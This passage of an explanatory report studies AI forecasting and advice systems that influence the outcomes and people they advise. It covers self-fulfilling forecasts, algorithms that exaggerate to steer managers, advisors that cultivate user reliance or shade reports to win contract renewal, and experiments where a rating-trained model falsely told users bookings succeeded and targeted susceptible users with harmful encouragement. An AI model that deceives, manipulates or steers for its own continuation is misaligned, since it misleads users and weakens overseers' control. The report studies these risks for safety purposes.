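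| Weight *s* | True chance after a forecast of 100% | Expected error of the honest 50% | Expected error of a 100% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecast of zero scores just as well as a forecast of 100 percent. At a weight of 0.8, both have an expected error of 0.10, but the forecast of zero leaves the client with a 10 percent chance of work. Scoring the software on accuracy therefore does not favor the forecast that helps the client.

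The weight depends on how often staff follow the forecast and how much their help changes outcomes. Suppose the weight would be 0.8 if staff followed every forecast. If they follow only 60 percent of forecasts, and the other clients keep their even chance, the weight is 0.48 and an honest forecast still scores best. Announcing that staff will follow every forecast would then make an extreme forecast score best, with no change to the software. If the service's help had half the effect, full compliance would give a weight of only 0.4, and an honest forecast would still score best.

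Above one half, the honest forecast has the largest expected error of any forecast. Perdomo proved more generally that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have the worst possible squared error when each alternative forecast is judged by the outcomes it would cause. A manager who tried several versions of the software and kept the most accurate one would discard the honest version.

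The example assumes that influence always pulls the chance toward the forecast, in a straight line and with the same weight for every forecast, and that the scoring or selection process takes this influence into account. Its most fragile assumption is the even starting chance. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, used the same straight-line model to prove that at any other starting chance between 0 and 1, an honest forecast does not earn the best expected score for any weight above zero, whichever strictly proper scoring rule the agency uses. If the client starts with a 30 percent chance of finding work and the weight is 0.3, the best-scoring report under squared error is 15 percent, which makes the true chance 25.5 percent. At a weight of 0.4, the best report is zero, and the client still finds work 18 percent of the time. The threshold at a weight of one half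 therefore applies only when the starting chance is even.

When a warning prompts help that works, a higher forecast makes the harm less likely, so the weight in the same formula is negative. More help makes the harm rarer and easier to predict, so the software scores better if it slightly overstates any risk that starts below one half, an error that an agency might welcome.

Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a flat fee and, after an audit, impose a penalty that tends to grow with the size of any misreport. This assumes an auditor can tell what the true chance was. Chan also points out that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

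### How far the best-scoring report can stray

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the true chance changes linearly with the forecast. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast short of certainty, there is a situation in which that forecast is the only honest one but another report scores higher. This can happen even when a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the true chance. If the relation between the forecast and the true chance is smooth and drawn at random from a broad enough family, the best-scoring report short of certainty has zero probability of being honest.

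They also proved limits on these errors. For an event that either happens or doesn't, let *s* now stand for the most that the true chance can change per unit of change in the forecast. Under squared-error scoring, the best-scoring report differs from the resulting chance by at most *s*/2, or 10 percentage points at a weight of 0.2. If *s* is below 1, the report is also within *s*/(2(1 − *s*)) of the honest forecast. That limit is 12.5 points at a weight of 0.2 and 50 points at a weight of 0.5. Logarithmic scoring has a lower limit on the gap between the report and the resulting chance, about 4.5 points at a weight of 0.2.

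For events with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the distortion as small as the agency likes, but it must penalize the same misreport much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, keeping reports within one percentage point of the truth at a weight of 0.5 requires penalizing a small misreport near two-thirds about 65 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. At a weight of 0.8, the ratio is nearly 800. A system trained this way might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one half, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small, and when the influence is small, the unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to it.

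In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influence, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the honest forecast, where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. The simulations are simplified and assume that influence is linear, so they give little indication of how large the error would be in a real agency.

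Honesty is also a limited safeguard, because a situation can have several honest forecasts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be honest. Squared-error scoring rates 10 and 90 equally, and both above 60, because they make the event easier to predict. The AI could therefore announce 90 percent, even though announcing 10 percent would be just as honest and would probably prevent the run.

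### Training that takes the outcome as given

Changing how a system learns may work better than changing its scoring rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers error by fitting current conditions, from steering, which lowers error by changing them. Suppose the employment service gives forecasts a weight of 0.8 and the software currently reports 50 percent. Under current conditions, switching to 100 percent would raise the expected error from 0.25 to 0.50. But the switch would also change the conditions, which would lower the error from 0.50 to 0.10. Training the software only on existing records would account for the increase but not the reduction.

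If the service retrains the software on each new batch of results, every new forecast equals the chance that the last one produced. Starting from 90 percent at a weight of 0.8, the forecasts fall to 82, then about 76, and reach 54 after ten rounds. Retraining moves the forecasts toward the honest one, even though an extreme forecast would score better. They move more slowly at higher weights, and at a weight of 1 they stay at 90 because the actual chance always equals the forecast.

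Oesterheld and colleagues show that a common form of machine learning has the same tendency. After each result, the training process moves the forecast toward what happened, treating that result as a fact the forecast could not have changed. On average these adjustments move the forecast toward the true probability, so it settles only when it matches that probability. By contrast, methods that try different forecasts and reinforce whichever scores best reward influence, and above a weight of one half they push the employment forecast away from 50 percent. An outer search that compares whole training methods by their accumulated scores can also restore the reward for influence, much as population-based training brought back cooperation in the game described earlier. The safeguard therefore depends on details of training that an agency buying software rarely sees.

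Forecasting software can still influence outcomes when it isn't rewarded for doing so. In the bank example, repeated retraining moves a forecast that starts at 55 percent down to 10 percent, and one that starts at 65 percent up to 90 percent. The starting forecast determines which result the depositors get, even though the software has been given no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider such a system safer than one that picks the result to improve its score, but they caution that training may never settle on a forecast and that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations.

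### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design in which people's reactions to an answer cannot affect its score. They were concerned with a far more capable system, which might word its answers to persuade people to release it from its restrictions. Their counterfactual oracle answers a question, and a random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts down with a score of zero, and people read the answer only after that. Occasionally an automated process hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

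The system can earn points only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if the answer stayed hidden. The agency sometimes has to act without the advice under this scheme, whereas under the lottery in the previous section it sometimes carries out a less favoured option.

One drawback is that the answers predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which may differ from what happens once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 if that forecast is published. A forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would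 have been accurate after publication. In the experiment, the error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

Another drawback is scarce feedback, since the system learns only from cases where its answer is hidden. An agency with 5,000 cases a year that hid one answer in a hundred would get 50 scored cases a year. It could not consult a second system of the same kind in those cases, because the first would then be forecasting outcomes that the second had influenced. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to give the treatment when the answer is hidden. An agency that has promised to carry out every recommendation would need to exempt these cases from the promise and have staff who can still decide them.

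People who want a warning often want a forecast of what would happen without the advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will help prevent them. Its version of the oracle hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real advice. The answers then depend on how well that model describes a world without them.

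Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the system to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. People do read these answers, and the design works worst when naming a possibility is enough to make it likely. Binding commitments create many questions of this kind. If an agency will approve or refuse a claim according to the system's answer, that answer decides the claim even when the system can only choose between two words.

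### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often add prediction models to their treatment protocols by setting a cut-off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hurt patients while the model appears to be working. In its example, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the rule withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

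In an invented example, the centre used to treat everyone, and 60 of every 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survived six months, compared with 40 of every 100 with fast-growing ones. The model learns these rates, and the centre commits to treating only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 50 percent. It therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival falls to 20 in every 100. A common measure of a model's quality, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. If the two groups are the same size, the 20 extra deaths per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours raise the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

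Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. If a treatment helps both groups and the hospital stops giving it to the group with poor forecasts, the AUC cannot fall, however well the model performed on old records. If a hospital instead starts giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, their results move closer to everyone else's and the AUC can drop, so managers may withdraw a model that was saving lives.

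A calibration check would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because only 20 percent of patients with a 40 percent survival forecast now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore indicate that the model is affecting outcomes, for better or worse. Retraining, the usual response, would restore calibration by lowering the forecast to 20 percent, but the rule would still deny treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such self-fulfilling feedback loops, in which a model prompts decisions that confirm its predictions and make the predicted outcome more common over time.

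This harm can occur even if the model isn't rewarded for influence. The model can be an ordinary formula fitted to old records, because the harm comes from the rule that turns its forecasts into treatment. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not patient data, so it doesn't show how often hospitals make this mistake. The simulations produced harmful models without extreme treatment effects, and some of those models had AUC gains of more than 0.1.

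*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, a group that could include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients may do even worse without the machine. If ECMO then improves enough to save some of them, a hospital that applies the cut-off rigidly will not find out.

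Some patients who were denied treatment would have died even with it, and the records don't distinguish their deaths from those that treatment could have prevented. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. In the radiotherapy example, if doctors still treated one in ten patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre might notice that 40 percent of them survived, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The comparison would be imperfect because doctors might have chosen the healthiest patients, but if doctors always followed the forecasts, there would be no treated patients to compare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend creating a comparison deliberately, by giving randomly selected caregivers access to the model and measuring whether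 their patients do better than other caregivers' patients.

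## Models of an advisor that can influence who follows it and for how long

The radiotherapy model in the previous section harmed patients because the centre used a fixed cut-off to turn the model's forecasts into treatment. When staff weigh each forecast against their own judgement, the same number can lead to different decisions, so an advisor can score better by fitting the number to the person who reads it. If the advisor and that person interact for years, the advisor can also gain by changing how much the person relies on it. In models of these two kinds of influence, binding commitments have both benefits and drawbacks.

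### Exaggerating to someone who discounts advice

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a loan manager who underweights high probabilities. An algorithm that has more information than the manager estimates an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.8. If it reports 0.8, the manager decides as if the chance were 0.67, so it must report 0.94 for him to decide as if the chance were 0.8. An algorithm scored on the final decision rather than on the accuracy of its report therefore does best by reporting 0.94.

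This manager acts on the square root of the reported odds. If the algorithm reports a chance of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, he acts as if the odds were 2 to 1. To make him act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report odds of 16 to 1, or a chance of about 0.94.

The algorithm can learn from past cases how the manager responds to its recommendations. For response curves of this family, Xu and Dean proved that a record of honest recommendations is enough, if the features the manager looks at vary enough and two applicants who looked identical to him received different recommendations. Such pairs are common because the algorithm sees more of the file than he does. A year of honest recommendations could therefore provide all the data needed to steer him later, without any experiments on applicants.

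Steering works only if some recommendation would produce the desired decision. No recommendation will bring a judge to 0.8 if he never goes above 0.6 for certain defendants. Xu and Dean also assume that the algorithm knows the right decision and that the person knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. If the manager were cautious because of something he noticed at the interview, reporting 0.94 would cancel the effect of that information along with his bias.

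People who average advice with their own first guess create a similar incentive. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor whose goal is to bring the final decision to a target. Suppose an official thinks a client needs 50 hours of home care a month, the advisor's target is 80, and the official gives the advice 60 percent of the weight. Recommending 80 hours would produce an award of only 68, so the advisor has to recommend 100 to get 80.

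Staff who sometimes ask a chatbot for a second opinion make this harder. Suppose the official consults a chatbot in half of all cases, it always suggests 50 hours, and he gives its suggestion half the weight in his decision. Under Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, the best recommendation rises to 110 hours. The official then awards 86 hours when he doesn't consult the chatbot and 68 when he does, so the advisor misses its target either way. In their online experiment with 69 participants, people who saw recommendations from both a company's AI and a personal one still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast, so it is reasonable to assume this kind of partial discounting.

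These models imply an argument for binding commitments, though neither paper makes it. If the agency and the algorithm's designers want the same decisions, a promise to carry out every recommendation exactly removes the reason to exaggerate. The algorithm gets a decision of 0.8 by reporting 0.8, and the client gets 80 hours because the recommendation is 80. In a special case of Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an advisor whose recommendation fully determines the decision states its target. Unexaggerated figures are also useful to later readers. In another of Xu and Dean's examples, a judge is more lenient toward women, and the algorithm gets a decision of 0.4 for two similar defendants by recommending 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. An appeal court reading the two files would conclude that the defendants were very different.

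If the software has already learned to exaggerate to a cautious manager by reporting 0.94, and the bank then starts to follow its reports literally, the bank will lend as if the chance were 0.94 until someone retrains the software. An agency that wants the benefit of literal compliance therefore has to remove the old exaggeration before promising to follow the reports.

Xu and Dean also worry about what they call "accountability laundering", in which a tool sold as a decision aid secretly steers its users, who remain answerable for decisions that the designer in effect made. An open commitment to follow the tool, by contrast, shows who controls the decisions.

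### When the agency and its advisor want different decisions

Exaggerated advice stops working once the person receiving it notices and compensates. Suppose a loan officer wants to favor a certain group and doubles the odds of repayment that the algorithm reports. For an applicant whose true chance is 0.5, an honest report leads to a decision of 0.67. The algorithm's designers want 0.5, so it learns to report 0.33. The officer notices and multiplies the reported odds by four, which brings the decision back to 0.67. To restore 0.5, the algorithm has to report 0.2, and after the next round 0.11. Xu and Dean show that if this continues, the algorithm ends up reporting nearly zero for almost everyone, and the officer can no longer use its reports to tell applicants apart.

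If the advisor and the decision maker anticipate each other from the start, the advice becomes less precise. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a well-informed advisor whose preferences differ from the decision maker's will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The reports are more informative when the preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

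For example, suppose the care agency's clients have needs spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours a month, and the agency wants to award exactly what each client needs. The advisor is a firm that also provides the care, and it prefers awards 10 hours above the need. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual award and the one it prefers. If the agency believed exact figures, the firm would add 10 hours to each. The most informative reports the agency can believe are "under 30" and "over 30", and its best responses are awards of 15 and 65 hours. For a client who needs exactly 30 hours, the firm would like an award of 40, which is 25 hours from either award, so the firm is indifferent between the two reports. If the firm preferred awards 25 or more hours above the need, no believable report would distinguish between clients.

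Now suppose the agency commits to awarding whatever the firm recommends. Every client then gets 10 hours too many, so the average squared error is 100. With the two coarse reports it is about 308, because a client who needs 35 hours and one who needs 100 both get 65. The agency therefore does better by following the biased firm than by interpreting its reports. According to Foerster and Habermacher's summary of Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), decision makers often hand over authority to avoid losing information in communication. In this example, though, the commitment beats ignoring the firm only while the firm's preferred excess is below about 29 hours.

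The agency can reduce the average squared error from 100 to about 87 by promising to follow every recommendation up to 90 hours and to award 90 when the firm asks for more. Promising to award 10 hours less than the firm recommends would not correct the bias, because the firm would then recommend 10 hours more.

Dessein also found that keeping a right to veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A likely reason is that an advisor who expects vetoes proposes what will be accepted, so its proposals reveal less about the case. This is an argument against the common compromise in which software recommends and staff may refuse. But the result concerns a person who knows less than the advisor and vetoes because their preferences differ, so it doesn't cover a caseworker who refuses a recommendation because of something the software could not see.

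In other models, the decision maker can do better without committing to follow advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official only through a senior one. If the senior official has the opposite bias, he can filter the junior's reports in a way that makes them more useful, so the minister can do better by keeping the decision than by giving it away. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), later published as *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns what matters to himself. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision maker will discount advice based on such information, and in the cases the paper identifies, he gathers information that is equally useful to both. The decision maker then does better by keeping the decision.

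With software, it is mostly the vendor who decides which data to collect and which outcomes to predict. Deimen and Szalay's argument suggests that a care firm has some reason to collect data on what clients need if the agency can discount its advice, but can concentrate on data that helps it plan profitable awards if its advice is binding. This extends their model, and it matters only if the vendor's research responds to such incentives.

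### What caseworkers know and how hard they look

Caseworkers often have information that software lacks. But Xu's test for when to leave a decision to them, described in the first section, implies that making them moderately better informed through training can leave the agency worse off if a person must decide every case. Suppose again that the agency wants to investigate once the chance of harm passes 30 percent, the caseworker waits for 50 percent, and the score puts the chance at 60 percent. If his own knowledge can move that estimate only to 55 or 65 percent, he investigates either way, as the agency wants. If better training lets him move it to 45 or 75 percent, he drops the cases at 45 percent, which the agency would have investigated. The agency gains from his knowledge only when the lower estimate falls below 30 percent.

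Xu also found that an agency which leaves decisions to such a caseworker may do best with a deliberately vague score. The best design is as precise as possible about one outcome but may withhold information about the other, because a more precise score would sometimes lead the caseworker to choose the action the agency likes less. An agency that acts directly on the score gains from every improvement in accuracy, so it has no reason to make the score vague. Like the argument about exaggeration, this favours commitment when the agency controls the design.

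Commitment also affects how much effort people put into cases that the AI cannot resolve. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of authority. An AI identifies the organisation's best option with some probability and otherwise finds nothing. A person may also find out what the options are worth, with a probability that depends on their effort. If the AI has authority, the organisation uses the person's findings only when the AI finds nothing, so the person has less reason to look.

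In the simplest version of the model, suppose the AI finds the best option 60 percent of the time, and the person gets half as much satisfaction from that option as from their own favourite. The person then works hard enough to learn the options' values 70 percent of the time if they have authority, and 40 percent of the time if the AI does. If the person's favourite is worth 0.9 to the organisation and the best option is worth 1, the organisation gets 0.81 when the person has authority and about 0.74 when the AI does. If the favourite is worth only 0.6, the organisation does better when the AI has authority, getting about 0.70 instead of 0.60.

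A better AI can also leave the organisation worse off. If the person's favourite option is worth 0.9 to the organisation and the AI in charge succeeds 80 percent of the time, the organisation gets about 0.84. With no AI it would get 0.9, because the person would look into everything. That assumption about unaided effort is generous, so the numbers exaggerate the danger, but the direction of the effect is more believable. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI, or even one whose choices the staff dislike, because it keeps people working. An agency considering a binding commitment should at least account for the staff attention it will lose in cases where the software has no answer.

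### Reliance that grows with use

In the models so far, people respond to advice either out of fixed habit or by reasoning about the advisor's motives. Their reliance can also grow because they use the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later the driver still wants to reach the same places but cannot find the way alone.

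Oberman writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes by the formula

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

δ is the share of existing reliance that fades in each round, and η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance. Because η multiplies 1 − ε, a message has less effect on someone who already follows most of the advice. If ε is 0.5, δ is 0.02 and η is 0.1, the next value of ε is 0.49 + 0.05, or 0.54. If η were the same for every message, ε would settle at η/(η + δ), about 0.83 in this example.

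The advisor earns the user's approval in each round and chooses between two kinds of message. An answering message is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful. It raises reliance but lowers approval by *c* in the current round. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an advisor question it less and rate it more highly, so approval also includes a bonus of α times ε. Cultivation therefore trades some approval now for more in every later round.

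In Oberman's example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01, and reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade. The first cultivating message raises approval by 0.01 in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 0.01 × 9, or 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message, so the advisor scores best by always answering. With a factor of 0.95, the gains are worth 0.01 × 19, or 0.19, and cultivating scores higher. The two strategies score equally at a factor of about 0.909. The formula for this patience threshold is *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)). If 5 percent of reliance faded in each round (δ = 0.05), the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an advisor with a factor of 0.95 would again score best by always answering.

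Cultivation stops by itself once reliance has too little room left to grow. In the example without fading, an advisor with a factor of 0.95 cultivates for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 47 percent, and then only answers. With a factor of 0.99, it stops when reliance reaches about 90 percent. Stopping offers little protection, since reliance stays at the level it has reached.

Suppose instead that the relationship consists of separate sessions and that reliance returns to zero after each one. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round raises approval in the remaining 14, which is worth 0.097 at a discount factor of 0.95. This is slightly less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message, so the best-scoring advisor never cultivates. In a session of 16 rounds, the message is worth 0.102, so the best-scoring advisor sends it.

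The advisor's behaviour changes suddenly, but the effect is small at first. In the 16-round session, the best-scoring advisor cultivates only once, and reliance reaches 1 percent. In a 30-round session, by the same arithmetic, it cultivates in the first 12 rounds, and reliance reaches about 11 percent. A developer who tested the system in short sessions would see no cultivation, even though the same reward would favour it in a long deployment.

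Oberman calls the reliance formula a caricature. The model treats reliance as one number, though a person may trust an assistant about routes but not about money. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from an odd detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third road. The bonus for reliance is an assumption, and without it the advisor would have no reason to cultivate reliance. The training experiments in the next section examine whether trained systems learn to do this.

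### What caps and resets limit

A safety check at launch gives little protection in this model. An inspector could confirm that nobody relies on the system yet and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, ε. The second condition always holds, because ε is defined as the share of behaviour that follows the message. The system would still meet that condition as reliance rose from zero to 90 percent.

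Oberman compares two stronger safeguards. The first is a cap, a limit on reliance that the interaction cannot change. An agency might impose one by having staff decide at least four cases in five without seeing the recommendation. The second is a periodic reset, such as wiping the assistant's memory, which returns reliance to a low level.

A cap on reliance limits how much control people can lose from that point on. Oberman measures control by the results a person could still secure if the advisor sent the worst possible messages. In the example, the person can choose a hard task they value or an easy one they don't, and both the answering and the cultivating messages direct them to the easy one. At 20 percent reliance, they can still be sure of doing the valued task four times in five. Even with a cap, a patient advisor gains by raising reliance until it reaches the limit.

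A reset, by contrast, removes the incentive to cultivate reliance if sessions are short enough, because the gains disappear before they make up for what the system gives up to get them. But it doesn't limit how high reliance can go within a session. A user may arrive already trusting the system, and a system whose messages each closed a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance could reach 77 percent by the fifteenth round. An agency worried about both the incentive and the level of reliance would need both safeguards.

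Neither safeguard undoes what has already happened. Oberman proves this with a world that has a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. If a cap holds reliance at 5 percent and the advisor always steers the person toward the bad state, the chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds is about 8 percent. An agency could face the same problem with decisions that nobody reverses, such as closing a care home, because a small share of steered decisions each year adds up.

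Caps and resets also don't restore skills that people lose through disuse. A driver who has come to depend on a navigation app still can't find the way without it, even if the app's memory is erased every night. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards knowledge of the user that may have been helpful. Oberman adds that an institution's cap depends on people who use the system themselves. If the managers who set the limit on reliance ask the same assistant whether to raise it, the limit is no longer independent of the assistant's advice.

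A harmless advisor can still reduce people's control in this model. If its messages always recommend what the person would have done anyway, the results are as good as before. But as reliance rises, the person becomes less able to get those results if the messages change. An agency whose software has given good advice for ten years may be in this position.

### Commitments that can lapse or widen

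Oberman's model describes one person and one assistant. Extending it to an institution, which is an inference and not part of the paper, suggests that a permanent commitment covering every case removes the assistant's incentive to cultivate reliance. The agency has set ε to 1 by rule, so the assistant has no more reliance to gain, and a flattering message only loses approval. But at an ε of 1 the agency can no longer secure any result by its own choices, so it gives up all at once the control that cultivation would have eroded slowly.

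The benefit of a commitment is also smallest where an agency is most likely to make one. If staff already follow nine recommendations in ten, like those of the child protection agency in the first section, a cultivating message adds only a tenth as much reliance as it would if they followed none. With a discount factor of 0.95, the advisor gains 0.019 from the message and loses 0.1 by sending it, so it had no incentive to cultivate reliance even before the agency announced the commitment. If staff follow only one recommendation in five, the advisor gains 0.152, which is more than it loses, so it does have an incentive. A commitment would remove that incentive by overruling staff who reject most of the advice and may have good reasons.

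Few commitments are permanent, since contracts expire, legislatures amend laws, and managers revise thresholds. When advice is binding only until a certain date, an advisor whose reward extends past that date also has an incentive to improve its chance of renewal. It might then depart from the recommendations it would otherwise have made. For example, shortly before managers review the contract, it could recommend fewer investigations of the kind that lead to complaints.

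Even a small influence over renewal can make shading a report worthwhile for the advisor. Suppose each further period of the commitment is worth 1 to the advisor, renewal is permanent and starts in the next period, and shading one report lowers the advisor's payoff by 0.1 now. With a discount factor of 0.9, renewal is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Shading is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 0.1/9, or about 1.1 percentage points. The table shows how this threshold changes with the discount factor and the length of the renewal.

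| Discount factor | Value of permanent renewal | Rise in the chance of permanent renewal at which shading pays | Rise needed if renewal lasts only three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 points | 11.4 points |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.1 points | 3.4 points |

Short renewals make shading less attractive, especially to a patient advisor. The last column assumes that the arrangement is certain to end after three periods. If the advisor expects further renewals, the value moves back toward that of a permanent arrangement, and the advisor has more reviews to influence.

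The incentive to shade reports is strongest just before a review. If the advisor had to shade its reports in all ten periods of a contract to influence the renewal decision, it would lose a total of 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.9, and the future renewal would be worth 3.49 when the contract began. Shading would then benefit the advisor only if it raised the chance of renewal by more than about 19 percentage points. If managers remember mainly the last period, the advisor can report accurately for nine periods and shade only in the tenth, and the threshold is again 1.1 points.

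An advisor can also gain by influencing whether the commitment is extended to more cases. Suppose its advice is binding in four-fifths of cases, and those cases are worth 1 per period to the advisor. Permanently extending the commitment to the rest would add 0.25 per period starting next period, which is worth 2.25 today at a discount factor of 0.9. A shaded report that loses the advisor 0.1 now is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of the extension by more than about 4.4 percentage points. Where high scores already bypass staff, as in Allegheny County, the advisor could widen the commitment by giving more cases high scores, without persuading anyone.

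The agency can make shading more expensive by also giving the advisor shares in the outcomes, as in the payment schemes described earlier, so that bad recommendations reduce the advisor's income. Increasing the cost of a shaded report from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the threshold for a permanent renewal from 1.1 to 5.6 points. This works only for shading that lowers the measured outcome.

Renewal may also become more likely without any shading. After several years under a binding commitment, an agency may have few caseworkers left who can decide cases unaided, so ending the arrangement would be slow and expensive. Renewal is then nearly certain, so the vendor has little to gain by shading its reports, for the same reason that cultivation stops when reliance is high. The vendor also has less reason to improve its reports.

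These effects require a reward that depends on what happens after the renewal date. Software scored separately on each case, with no outer loop selecting among versions, has no such reward, whatever the terms of the agency's contract. But if the vendor keeps the versions whose clients renew, the software it keeps may skew its recommendations before reviews, even though the contract isn't part of its training score.

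## Training experiments on whether AI systems learn to influence the people they advise

An advisor that would score higher by influencing people may still never learn to do it. Training can only strengthen behaviour the system happens to produce, and commercial language models usually start with safety training that discourages manipulation. In most experiments on the question, software simulated the people receiving the advice.

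### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from simulated users played by other language models. Each round of training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies users had liked and less likely to produce the kinds they had disliked. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

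Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and then decided for themselves. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This setting comes closest to institutional advice because the reward depended on what people did with the recommendation, though Williams and colleagues concede it is unrealistic.

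They also tested whether the model would single out susceptible people. In conversations resembling therapy, most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a few preferred encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising everyone else properly. It could identify them from details of their background, and it still targeted them when those details did not describe them as gullible.

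Spot checks can easily miss this. If software treats two of an agency's 100 caseworkers differently because they are easier to persuade, an auditor who samples 20 caseworkers at random has a 64 percent chance of picking neither. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original model.

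Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

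Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. That is small by current standards. As with the recommenders that Krueger and colleagues tested, stronger systems may exploit opportunities for influence that weaker ones miss.

Simulated users may be easier to influence than people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), real participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A system can therefore earn high ratings without changing people's decisions. The study doesn't show that a chatbot trained to change donations would fail to do so.

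The conversations in Williams and colleagues' main experiments had only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments therefore support the claim that training on approval can produce manipulation within a conversation, but don't test Oberman's prediction that a patient advisor will build reliance over many sessions.

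### Training that misled real evaluators

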